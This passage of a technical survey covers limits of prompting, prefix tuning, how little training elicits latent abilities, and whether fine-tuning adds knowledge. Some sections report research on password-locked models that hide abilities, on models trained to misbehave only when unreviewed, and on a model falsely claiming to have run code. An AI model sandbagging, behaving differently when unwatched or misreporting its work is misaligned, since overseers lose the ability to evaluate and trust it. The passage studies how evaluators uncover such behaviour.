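With the generic instruction, the models solved no additional problems, though their first mistake tended to come later in the answer. With all 90 hints, they did worse than with only the matching hint, sometimes using an idea meant for a different problem, but they still did much better than with no prompt. The researchers made the hints by condensing the answers, so the gains measure how well a model uses help that someone else has worked out.

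### No single model for every set of answers

Yu and colleagues proved a more general limit for prompts of polynomial length, meaning at most c·L^d tokens, where L is the length of the longest answer and c and d are constants. For some sets of queries, every transformer has at least one set of answers that no such prompt can make it produce to within a given loss. The proof uses two queries that become harder for the model to distinguish as the prompt gets longer. If the answers have a maximum length, the limit disappears, and one can build a transformer that a prompt can make produce any set of answers to those queries.

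This seems to conflict with the theorem that a single transformer can compute any computable function with the right prompt. Yu and colleagues point out that Qiu and colleagues built their transformer specially to be Turing-complete. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues' theorem covers every transformer of the kind it defines. The two papers also use different definitions. Qiu and colleagues used hardmax attention, so a long prompt need not blur two queries together as it does with Yu and colleagues' softmax. The Turing-complete model also writes out its working before the answer, and this working counts as error under Yu and colleagues' loss, which covers the whole output.

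### Finding the prompt

Finding the best hard prompt can be very difficult, even when a good one exists. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether any polynomial-length prompt reaches a given loss is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a search for a prompt. The puzzle is to determine whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met, such as "A or B or not C". The researchers build a transformer with one token for each variable. Including that token often enough in the prompt sets the variable to true, and leaving it out sets it to false. The transformer gives high probability to each step of the required answer only if the prompt satisfies the corresponding condition. A method that always found the right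 prompt quickly could therefore solve these puzzles quickly, even if it worked only for a single query and answer.

Yu and colleagues say that their result applies only to finding the globally optimal prompt, not to practical methods that settle for a local optimum. A firm needs only a good prompt, and a language model trained on text does not encode a logic puzzle. Small experiments suggest, however, that the difficulty extends beyond contrived cases. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (2025), Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues studied networks trained on binary sequences and found that even exhaustive search did not reliably identify the optimal prompt. The best prompts were often unintuitive without knowing the pretraining data, and examples from the target task, the obvious choice for a prompt, could be far from optimal.

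A prompt found by search may also fit its examples by luck. Yu and colleagues proved that ruling this out for every model and task requires a number of examples proportional to the prompt's length. With a 100,000-token vocabulary, their bound requires about 945,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a 100-token prompt's success rate on the examples is within ten percentage points of its true rate. They also constructed cases in which a 38-token prompt fits all 100 examples but fails almost everywhere else.

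Those numbers are far too pessimistic for ordinary prompt writing. The guarantee has to hold for every string of tokens, including gibberish that happens to encode the answers, but a person who writes down the firm's sorting rules isn't choosing among all those strings. The warning matters more for automatic search, which may try thousands of odd prompts on a few dozen labelled emails. The firm should set aside some labelled emails to test the prompt the search picks.

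### What a prefix does to attention

The Bayesian account describes a model from the outside, by its predictions. Petrov and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, looked at what happens inside an attention layer when someone adds a trained prefix. If the prefix takes a share a of a token's attention, the layer's output at that token becomes

new output = (1 − a) · old output + a · v,

where v is a vector that depends on the prefix and not on the input. The attention on every other token shrinks by the same factor, 1 − a.

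Suppose an attention head gives 0.6 of its attention to "refund", 0.1 to "lawyer" and 0.3 to the rest of an email. If a prefix takes half of the attention, these weights fall to 0.30, 0.05 and 0.15. "Refund" still gets six times as much as "lawyer". No prefix can change that ratio in the first layer, but fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that compute the attention scores. Hard and soft prompts are special cases of prefixes, so they have the same limit.

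By adding v, the prefix can still select among skills the model already has. Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer on four tasks in equal shares: sorting ten digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. With a prefix trained for one task, it did that task correctly at least 90% of the time.

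A prefix failed when the pretrained model lacked the skill. A one-layer transformer trained only to sort in ascending order did so with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a one-vector prefix got 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

A prefix could also make a model combine skills it had already learned. The researchers trained a 40-layer model on the same four tasks, then tuned a ten-vector prefix for sorting in ascending order and adding one to each digit, which the model had never done together. The prefix succeeded 93% of the time. Another prefix, for replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, succeeded only 1% of the time. That task requires counting. The small number of trained values doesn't explain the failure, because a rank-1 LoRA in a four-layer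 model reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trained values got 0%.

The argument is less clear-cut for deeper models, because the vector that a prefix adds in one layer changes the input to the next, and so can change that layer's attention. Petrov and colleagues argue that this influence is still more limited than fine-tuning, because the new terms in each attention score depend on one token at a time, whereas fine-tuning can change how pairs of tokens interact. They left open whether prefixes could be universal approximators. They later proved that prefixes can be if the model's weights are built for that purpose, which is consistent with prefixes failing on a model trained to sort digits.

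Longer prefixes may not help much either. The 2023 paper found that attention was spread over the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input, so most of the flexibility that extra vectors provide went unused. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, reported that performance rose with prefix length up to 10 vectors for turning tables into text and 200 for summarisation, then fell slightly.

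### From toy models to large ones

Petrov and colleagues at first concluded that prompts and prefixes cannot teach tasks that need new attention patterns. In their April 2024 revision, they wrote that these methods "may not be able to" do so. The softer wording is right because their experiments mostly used very small models, and they say it remains to be seen how far the limits apply to large ones.

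The mechanism is also disputed. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of large language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more, yet performance was still poor. The formula above does allow attention to change in later layers. But if the reported results are right, a fixed attention pattern is probably not the main reason prefixes do badly in those models.

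It is harder to decide what counts as a new task for a model trained on much of the internet. In the sorting experiments, the researchers knew every skill the model had learned in pretraining, but no one has such a list for a large model. The 2023 paper predicts that a model will fail to translate into a language absent from its training data, however many translated sentences the prompt contains. Whether it fails depends on which skills the task requires. A large model's training data includes dictionaries, grammars and language textbooks, so the model may already have learned how to look up words and apply unfamiliar grammatical rules. Petrov and colleagues allow for something like this when they say that prompting can be powerful if the model has transferable skills.

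Genewein and colleagues also caution that large models may depart from the Bayesian ideal because of limited data, limited size or imperfect training. Still, their theory explains why broader pretraining should extend what a prompt can reach. If pretraining had also included sequences made of blocks, with a new choice between two coins at the start of each block, a prompt could convey the two-coin mixture by showing several blocks, some with about 20% heads and others with about 80%. The predictor could then infer that the next block will be one kind or the other, and after ten heads in that block it would give heads a probability of about 0.80. A prompt can select the mixture in this case because pretraining covers it as a single task.

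Text makes this easier still, because a prompt can state the task as well as show examples of it. The coin predictor has only two tokens, so a prompt can't tell it that the bias is either 0.2 or 0.8. A language model can be given that sentence, and its pretraining data probably included many passages in which someone states a rule and then applies it. The email sorter benefits in the same way, because its pretraining data probably included examples of someone following a written page of exceptions, even though it did not include the firm's own page.

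Solomonoff's predictor is an idealised mixture of every computable way of generating sequences. Genewein and colleagues show that a suitable prompt can make it approximate any computable target, including mixtures. Their argument uses samples from the target as prompts, and these must grow longer as the approximation improves. Whether short prompts would also work is an open problem, even for this ideal predictor.

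## How little training brings out an ability the model already has

A small change to a model's weights sometimes gets it to do a task that no prompt can. In the coin experiments, a rank-4 LoRA reproduced the two-coin mixture when no prompt could. Large pretrained models can also improve a lot after very small changes, which researchers often take as evidence that the models already had the ability. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the change was small in the number of weights trained, the number of examples, or the amount the model learned from them.

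### A hundred numbers out of billions

The researchers behind *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* took small changes to an extreme. They chose parameters (a model's trainable numbers) at random, trained only those and kept everything else fixed. They then calculated how much of the gain from full fine-tuning this recovered:

recovered = (score with few parameters − score before) ÷ (score with full fine-tuning − score before).

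Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the gap between a model's score before fine-tuning and its score after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. For a model that scores 20% before fine-tuning and 80% after full fine-tuning, that would mean scores of up to 50% and 77%. The relationship held across task formats, subject areas, and model sizes and families, including for reasoning models and when models could use more computation on each answer.

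Even parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods normally train far more parameters than this. At rank 1, LoRA adds 8,192 trainable numbers to one matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, and *How Low Can You Go* (2026) puts the total for a model with 7 billion weights in the millions. Newer variants train fewer. LoRA-XS splits each weight matrix into factors, freezes them and trains only a small square matrix placed between them. TinyLoRA builds that small matrix from fixed random ones and trains only how much of each to include. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), which introduced TinyLoRA, updates of less than a kilobyte often came close to the performance of full fine-tuning, but this worked well only for large models trained by reinforcement learning.

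A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. To see what such a curve implies, suppose that 100 parameters recover 50% and 10,000 recover 95%, and that the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase then multiplies the ratio of recovered to unrecovered gap by about 4.4:

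| Trained parameters | Share of gap recovered (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 99% |

In the researchers' simplified explanation of the pattern, each trained parameter helps encode how to reach knowledge that the model already holds. Similarly, a library call number is much shorter than the book it locates, and it is useless if the library doesn't have the book. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, less than half the size of the program that brought out Olmo3 32B's grade-school mathematics.

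The parameter counts are upper bounds on the minimum, since a better choice of parameters might do the same with fewer. Training even 100 parameters may take thousands of examples, and the whole model has to run on each one, so the bill may not be small. The measure is also relative to full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning only lifts a score from 20% to 24%, recovering 95% of the gap gives 23.8%, and the model still can't do the task.

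### Measuring what the model learned in bits

Donoway and colleagues propose a measure that counts neither parameters nor examples. It starts from the model's loss on each correct answer, measured in bits. A loss of 1 bit means that the model gave the correct answer a probability of one half, and a loss of 3 bits means one eighth. The researchers record the loss on each training example just before the model trains on it, add these losses up, and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples. The result is the excess description length:

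EDL = (sum of first-encounter losses) − (number of examples × final test loss).

Suppose a model is trained on four examples, with losses of 3.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5 bits, and ends with a test loss of 0.5 bits. The losses add up to 5.1 bits, and four new examples would take 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 bits, so the excess description length is 3.1 bits. The first example contributes 2.5 of those bits, the second 0.5, the third 0.1 and the fourth none.

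The name comes from data compression. Suppose two people have identical copies of a model and the same training procedure, but only one has the labels. That person sends the labels one at a time, compressed using the model's predictions, and both people train their copies on each label after it is sent. Sending all the labels takes 5.1 bits and leaves both people with the same fine-tuned model. Encoding the labels of four new examples with that model would still take 2.0 bits, so the other 3.1 bits are the reusable information the model learned from the training data.

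Because of the subtraction, the measure counts only learning that carries over to new examples. If a coin toss decides each yes-or-no label, for example, each label takes 1 bit to encode before the model has trained on it. The model may memorise all of these labels during training, but new ones still take 1 bit each, so the excess description length is zero.

A single example can be enough to bring out an ability the model already has. Suppose a model can apply eight rules and assigns them equal probability, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. The model then gives "yes" a probability of one eighth. Learning that "yes" is correct provides 3 bits of information, which is enough to rule out the other seven rules. The model can then answer every question of this kind, although the example taught it none of the rules.

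The figure depends on the training procedure, so comparisons between tasks or models require the same procedure. For example, a learning rate that is too low keeps the early losses high, which can raise the total without the model learning more. So far, the theory covers only training on example answers, not reinforcement learning.

### The signatures of elicitation and teaching

Donoway and colleagues predict that elicitation and teaching produce different curves as the training set grows. Two invented tasks at a parts supplier illustrate the prediction. In both, the model reads an order and gives one of eight answers.

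In the elicitation task, every order form has eight fields with different contents, and the right answer is always the contents of the same field. The model can read the form but has not been told which field the supplier wants. One example provides the 3 bits of information needed to identify the field, and later examples add none.

In the teaching task, the supplier has 100 product codes and has assigned each to one of eight depots without any pattern. The model has to see each code once. A new code costs 3 bits and a repeated one costs nothing. Donoway and colleagues analyse tasks like this as a version of the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many random draws it takes to collect a full set. For K items worth Δ bits each, the expected excess description length after n examples is approximately

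KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)].

With K = 100 and Δ = 3, the two tasks compare as follows:

| Examples | Elicitation: total bits | Elicitation: bits per example | Teaching: total bits | Teaching: bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.06 | 27 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 79 | 0.79 |
| 180 | 3 | 0.02 | 161 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 3 | 0.006 | 288 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 300 | 0.30 |

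The teaching total starts low because what the model has learned doesn't yet apply to most new orders. After ten examples it knows at most ten codes, and its test loss is still about 2.7 bits. As it learns more codes, each example becomes more useful, until most examples repeat codes it already knows. The bits per example therefore rise and then fall, while in the elicitation task they fall from the start. Measurements at only 500 and 1,000 examples would show bits per example falling in both tasks, though the totals would still differ by a factor of about 100.

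Donoway and colleagues found the predicted curves in experiments on arithmetic and reasoning, using Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. Their best evidence comes from teaching a model a skill beforehand, such as multiplication written in operator notation, and then measuring how much information it needed for a task that uses the skill. The amount fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the curve changed from the teaching shape to the elicitation shape. Because the task stayed the same, its difficulty can't explain the difference. *Bits That Count* reports experiments that also covered reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. In many cases, a few bits from one example brought out a large part of a model's best performance.

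The measure may also help in choosing the size of a LoRA. Donoway and colleagues found that training few parameters does noticeably worse than full fine-tuning once the model must absorb more than a certain number of bits per trained parameter. This threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits in elicitation and above 1 bit in teaching. They have no theory that predicts these values.

### Learning the answer format

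Part of almost any fine-tuning gain comes from learning what an answer should look like. The model that barely knows Hungarian at first scores zero on sorting the firm's Hungarian email. A few examples are enough to teach it the five folder names, and picking one at random would then score 20%. If full fine-tuning would bring the model to 90%, those few examples have already produced 22% of the gain without teaching it any Hungarian.

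So when training a hundred parameters recovers half of a gap, some of that gain may come from learning the format. Learning the format also affects excess description length. A format is simple and quick to learn, so the first examples yield many bits and the next ones yield fewer, which looks like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues predict that in a teaching task the bits per example will then rise again as the model starts to learn the ability itself. If an experiment stops before that rise, researchers would mistake teaching for elicitation.

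They recommend scoring only the tokens that carry the answer, so that in "The answer is 42" only "42" counts. Another remedy is to show the model the format first, through clear instructions, a few examples in the prompt or general instruction tuning, and measure the gain from that baseline. In the Hungarian email example, the fair baseline is the model's score once it has learned to answer with a folder name.

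### A thousand examples, or twenty-nine

LIMA's 1,000 examples were enough to teach a base model to answer in a style people liked, roughly as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. In 2025, the s1 project applied the same approach to reasoning by fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 problems with the reasoning written out. The model became much better at competition mathematics. Style is a less convincing explanation for that improvement, because a mathematics problem has a right answer.

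*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reduced the number of examples to 29, all reasoning traces (written-out solutions) from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Fine-tuning on them substantially improved the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights improved only slightly or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the text of held-out traces. This suggests that the small models learned to write like R1 but couldn't carry out the reasoning, while the large one already could and needed only a little training to do it at length. A rank-1 LoRA with 0.03% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning also substantially improved the 32-billion-weight model.

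Twenty-nine examples may still contain a lot of information. If each trace is 5,000 tokens long, the training set has 145,000 tokens of detailed work by a stronger model, which could teach some habits of reasoning as well as select ones the starting model already has. Qwen's developers had also post-trained the starting models before the experiment, so it can't show that pretraining alone supplied the ability.

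The main challenge to the superficial alignment hypothesis was the finding that mathematics scores kept rising as researchers added examples. A handful of examples therefore doesn't bring out everything fine-tuning can achieve. But the later examples may not have taught the model anything new, because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, accuracy can rise with more data whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or teaches a new one.

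An experiment without correct labels helps to separate what a model already knows from what fine-tuning teaches it. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* started from a base model's own predictions, used them as examples in the next round of prompting, and made the predictions logically consistent with one another. With about 2,000 examples, repeatedly fine-tuning on labels produced this way recovered 91–99% of the gain from fine-tuning on correct labels. The model was given no correct answers, so the gain must have come from what it already knew. With about 30,000 examples, correct labels worked better, which suggests that large labelled datasets contain something the model can't supply itself.

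### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Nobody knows for certain which abilities an ordinary model had before fine-tuning. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in the models they tested. They say a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to act as a professional translator from French, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

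To hide an ability, they trained a capable model on two kinds of example. When the prompt contained a password, the target was a good answer. When it didn't, the target was an answer from a much weaker model. The result was a model that did well with the password and badly without it. The researchers then tried to restore its performance by fine-tuning, without using the password:

| Task | Capable model | Weaker model it imitated | Good examples needed to restore most of the performance |
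|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Often one |
| Competition mathematics | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Often one |
| Explaining bugs in code | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Few, but performance stayed well below the level with the password |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | A few hundred |

On the first three tasks, training on 512 examples worked little better than training on four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple choice needed more because each example is less informative and easier to memorise. The label of a four-option question carries 2 bits if the model can only guess the answer, while a complete program contains hundreds of tokens that the weaker model would have been unlikely to write. For the bug explanations, they suspect the model had trouble imitating the example answers, because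 training on answers in its own style restored nearly all of its performance.

Recovery also transferred to problems unlike those in the training set. Training on examples from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others. When the researchers hid both programming and mathematics in one model, examples from either could help restore the other, even when each had its own password. On MMLU, transfer varied by subject. Examples from a field the researchers had never hidden were not very effective.

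The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When they came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the fine-tuned model did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below its own hidden level of ability, however many examples it was trained on. Demonstrations may therefore fail to bring out an ability that no available demonstrator can match. Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, often restored most of the performance, but it failed when the model's starting answers were almost never right.

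### When prompting fails to find a hidden ability

Since a password restores all of these models' abilities, a working prompt always exists, and the difficulty is finding it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a network's internal state while it runs. They tested them on password-locked models and on a new kind designed to resist elicitation. The new kind was trained with circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal states on chosen material.

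On multiple-choice questions, prompting could bring out the real ability of both kinds of model, but steering could not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability. Combining methods also improved results. Hofstätter and colleagues conclude that evaluators should fine-tune whenever they can.

A prompt needs to shift only one token to change a multiple-choice answer, while a program has to be right from beginning to end. This may not fully explain the gap between the two tasks, but it means that success with prompts on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that prompts will also work for long outputs.

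### Tendencies in larger models

In November 2026, Kane, Jiao and colleagues used small amounts of training to look for hidden behaviours instead of hidden skills (*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*). They first trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave, each in one way, such as leaving out obvious risks or doing only part of a job, but only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review the answer. Each version had a control that always behaved well. Ten standard methods for provoking bad behaviour could not distinguish the versions from the controls.

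Fine-tuning could distinguish a model that already had a misbehaviour from its control, if the training was restricted enough. The researchers trained a random 5% of the parameters on 450 blatant examples of the misbehaviour, and each model that already had it learned to show it widely, faster than its control did. Neither model learned anything when too few parameters were trained, and both learned the behaviour when all of them were, so the difference disappeared. For most of the behaviours, the gap was widest when 3% to 10% of the parameters were trained.

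The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it never ran, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained 5% of a LoRA on examples of each behaviour. This produced 64% of the effect of training the whole LoRA for the false claims about code, and none of the effect for the other two behaviours.

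These updates are much larger than the 10 to 100 parameters in the earlier experiment. Even a rank-1 LoRA for a model with 7 billion weights has millions of parameters, so 5% of the LoRA is at least tens of thousands. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit, so it's too early to say how useful it would be in practice.

### Planted abilities and natural ones

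An ability that researchers trained a model to hide may be easier to recover than one the model has never used well. In most of the password experiments, the model first learned to do the task properly and then learned to conceal that ability. The concealment could be so shallow that almost any further training would disturb it. One control experiment provides slight evidence for this. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on the weaker model's answers, which should have taught them nothing, but performance still rose slightly on two of the four tasks.

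A toy experiment tested whether the main result depends on hiding the ability late in training. Small transformers with 18 million weights learned 32 simple functions on lists of four numbers, and had to apply two of them in a row. Without the password, 16 of the functions were supposed to leave the list unchanged. Some models learned all the functions first and the password rule afterwards, while others learned both together from the beginning. The models that learned both together needed two to four times as much data to recover to the same level. They still needed only a small number of examples, which suggests that the result does not depend entirely on late hiding.

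Natural abilities may differ in other ways. The password experiments used models that the researchers had made good at the task, so the strong behaviour was probably easy to bring out. An ability that a model picked up from scattered passages in pretraining may be harder to bring out, and may depend on context in a more complicated way than whether a password is present. Greenblatt and colleagues mention both possibilities, and add that they can use their models to test only for abilities that some prompt could bring out.

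A need for more training doesn't show that an ability is missing, either. As a control for their work on Gemma3-27b-it, Kane and colleagues trained the model to answer English questions in Greek. That took at least 25% of the LoRA's parameters, while 5% was enough to bring out a natural tendency to write as if distressed. Gemma is multilingual, so it could almost certainly write Greek already, but it didn't normally do so when the question was in English. The amount of training needed therefore depends on how far the desired behaviour is from what the model usually does, as well as on what the model knows.

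### Cheap to learn without being there

Researchers can also test the inference in the other direction, by leaving something out of training and measuring how much training a model later needs to learn it. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports such a test with 7-billion-weight models. The researchers included sentences that state a country's capital in the training data but never trained the models to predict the capital's name. When they later trained the final checkpoints to predict these names, the models reached the target level with 1.1% to 1.8% of the tokens that untrained models had needed.

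If an ability counts as latent when a little training brings it out, the capitals were latent, even though the models had never trained on the answers. The models had presumably learned from other text that Paris and France go together, which made the missing fact easy to add. Pretraining helped much more with learning true pairs than arbitrary ones. When the researchers shuffled the capitals among the countries, the final checkpoint needed 12 times as many tokens to learn the false pairs as the true ones, compared with 1.3 times as many for an untrained model.

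This blurs the line between elicitation and teaching. A model can have most of the parts of an ability but not the ability itself, and a little training may then supply the rest. The distinction hardly matters to a firm deciding whether to fine-tune, since the cost is low in both cases.

The success of tiny updates doesn't show that fine-tuning can make a model do any task. Most of the experiments used tasks that pretraining text covers extensively, such as arithmetic, science questions and programming. They also measured success against full fine-tuning, so a task that full fine-tuning can't improve would not show up as a failure of the small update. We can't infer from these results how well fine-tuning would work on tasks that depend on information absent from the pretraining data.

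A tiny update can't work for some of those tasks. Storing the labels for the million emails sorted without any rule takes a million bits, and a hundred 16-bit parameters can hold only 1,600.

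## Whether fine-tuning adds new knowledge and skills

Full fine-tuning can store far more new information than an update of a hundred parameters, but it may still do little more than change how the model uses what it learned in pretraining. Researchers have investigated this by comparing the same network before and after fine-tuning.

### Changes inside the network

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, worked with small transformers whose training they controlled completely. In the main experiment, they pretrained a model to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, the letter was almost always *a*. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and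 adding one.

Models that had almost never counted *b* in pretraining took the shortcut and soon stopped counting *a* correctly. They still had the old ability, though, because when Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 well-chosen neurons (single units of the network), the model could count *a* again and did worse at its new task. Jain and colleagues call such a small, removable change a wrapper.

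Fine-tuning sometimes made deeper changes in another kind of model, which the researchers had compiled directly from a short program. When they used a high learning rate and data without the shortcut, fine-tuning changed which letters the model attended to.

They also trained small language models on children's stories, fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists, and then retrained them to write twists. After the fine-tuning, one model still put a twist in 44% of its stories, and 30 steps of retraining raised that to 81%. The same retraining raised the share only from 12% to 31% in a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. This is good evidence that the first model had kept the ability to write twists. But the control also reached 81% after 3,000 steps, so fine-tuning could teach it to write twists with about 100 times as much training. The control never became quite as good as the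 first model at predicting such stories.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in a full-sized model, Llama-7B. They gave the model a list of seven boxes, each containing one object, and asked what was in a particular box. The base model got 66% right. Versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%, although arithmetic has no obvious connection with the task.

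The researchers traced the base model's answers to a circuit of 72 attention heads. With the other heads disabled, this circuit scored 66% in the base model and 72% to 73% in the models fine-tuned on arithmetic. They concluded that fine-tuning mainly improves a mechanism the model already developed in pretraining.

Their numbers support this only in part. The old circuit reproduces 88% to 89% of the tuned models' accuracy, but most of that accuracy was there before fine-tuning. The old circuit accounts for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points that fine-tuning added. The rest depends on other heads, and the tuned models' own circuits contained 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. Fine-tuning adds no heads to a network, so it must have given existing heads a new use.

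In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) partly agree with the wrapper account. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In the largest model, the two versions had almost the same internal states through the first 56 layers and diverged only near the output.

Training only those last layers worked badly, even though the changes there look like a wrapper. On grade-school mathematics, a LoRA trained on the last fifth of the smallest OLMo2 model scored 13.5%, compared with 19% for one spread over all the layers. With the 7-billion-weight model, a LoRA on one of the inner fifths scored 37.5%, compared with 28% for all layers. The layers that change most in ordinary fine-tuning are therefore not the ones where training helps most, and a useful update may have to change the computation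 deeper inside the network than a wrapper does.

### New facts

Facts make a cleaner test than skills, because researchers can ask a model for a fact before training it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions about people, places and organisations. They asked each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and sorted the facts by how the model answered:

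| Category | Base model's answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Its most probable answer is right with every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | Its most probable answer is right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only random samples are ever right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the test measured how training affected the model's existing knowledge.

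The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all. With a training set that was half unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8%. A simple formula fits the results well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ size of set) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ size of set).

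So if the model learns unknown facts that make up 10% of the training set, its accuracy drops by about 0.8 percentage points. But after 50 passes through a set of only unknown facts, the model got 55.8% of highly known questions right, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early.

The damage also spread to kinds of question that were not in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers it has no basis for. A later paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), suggests a further cause: after a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to give that fact's answer in unrelated contexts.

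Stopping early or leaving out the unknown facts avoided most of the harm, but the model then learned few or none of those facts. A third remedy was to replace the answers about unknown facts with "I don't know". The model was then right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, and longer training did not lower that figure. But it answered only 59% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right instead of 43%.

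Fine-tuning worked better with facts the model partly knew. Training on these "maybe known" facts gave 69.9% accuracy on other facts of that kind, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts. The test facts were not in the training set, so this gain came from better use of what the model had already stored.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model and presented each fact as a single question and answer, which may be a poor way to teach a fact.

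### How much text a new fact takes

Pretraining text usually states a well-known fact many times and in many ways, while a fact in a private document may appear only once. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a model can need thousands of examples of a fact to learn it reliably, so training directly on a small collection works badly. One solution is to have a language model rewrite the documents many times, as summaries, dialogues, case studies or questions, and then train on the rewritten versions.

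*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 200 short passages, about 30,000 tokens in total, and used seven fixed instructions to produce 3,200 rewrites of each. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the resulting 120 million tokens raised its accuracy on questions about the passages, asked without the passages in the prompt, from 31.3% to 91.3%. The first 22 million tokens were enough to reach 87.7%. Without this training, the model scored 91.4% when the passages were in the prompt.

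Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, let the model choose its own way to study each document, such as putting events on a timeline or inventing quiz questions. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia:

| Training | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| The documents themselves, repeated | 15.9% |
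| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Study methods chosen by the model | 66.3% |
| None, but with the documents in the prompt | 65.9% |

The best result took about 4 billion generated words, more than a million for each question. To cover all 6 million Wikipedia articles, Lin and colleagues generated a trillion tokens, or about 167,000 per article. The resulting 8-billion-weight model beat the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on factual questions.

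Longer texts have been harder to teach. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) used 455 million synthetic tokens to teach Llama 3 8B a collection of articles and stories. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, and each doubling of the synthetic text added about the same number of points. Tang and colleagues reached only 57.0% with the same number of tokens and their own rewrites.

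The expansion doesn't always need to be so large. *DKL* (2026) trained on the source document plus generated questions and answers. When the generated text was half as long as the document, results were only 2.24% worse than with eight times as much. A rival method improved by more than 10% with the same increase, so the amount of text needed depends heavily on the method.

These experiments show that fine-tuning can make a model recall a body of text, but some of the facts may not have been new to it. Pretraining data normally includes Wikipedia, which is partly why Lin and colleagues chose it, so some of the improvement may have come from reinforcing facts the model had already weakly learned. Gekhman and colleagues' unknown facts also came from public data, and the model may have seen some of those too, but at least it had failed to produce any of them in 170 attempts.

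For the firm with its page of email rules, a 4,000-fold expansion would turn a 600-token page into 2.4 million tokens of training text.

### New skills

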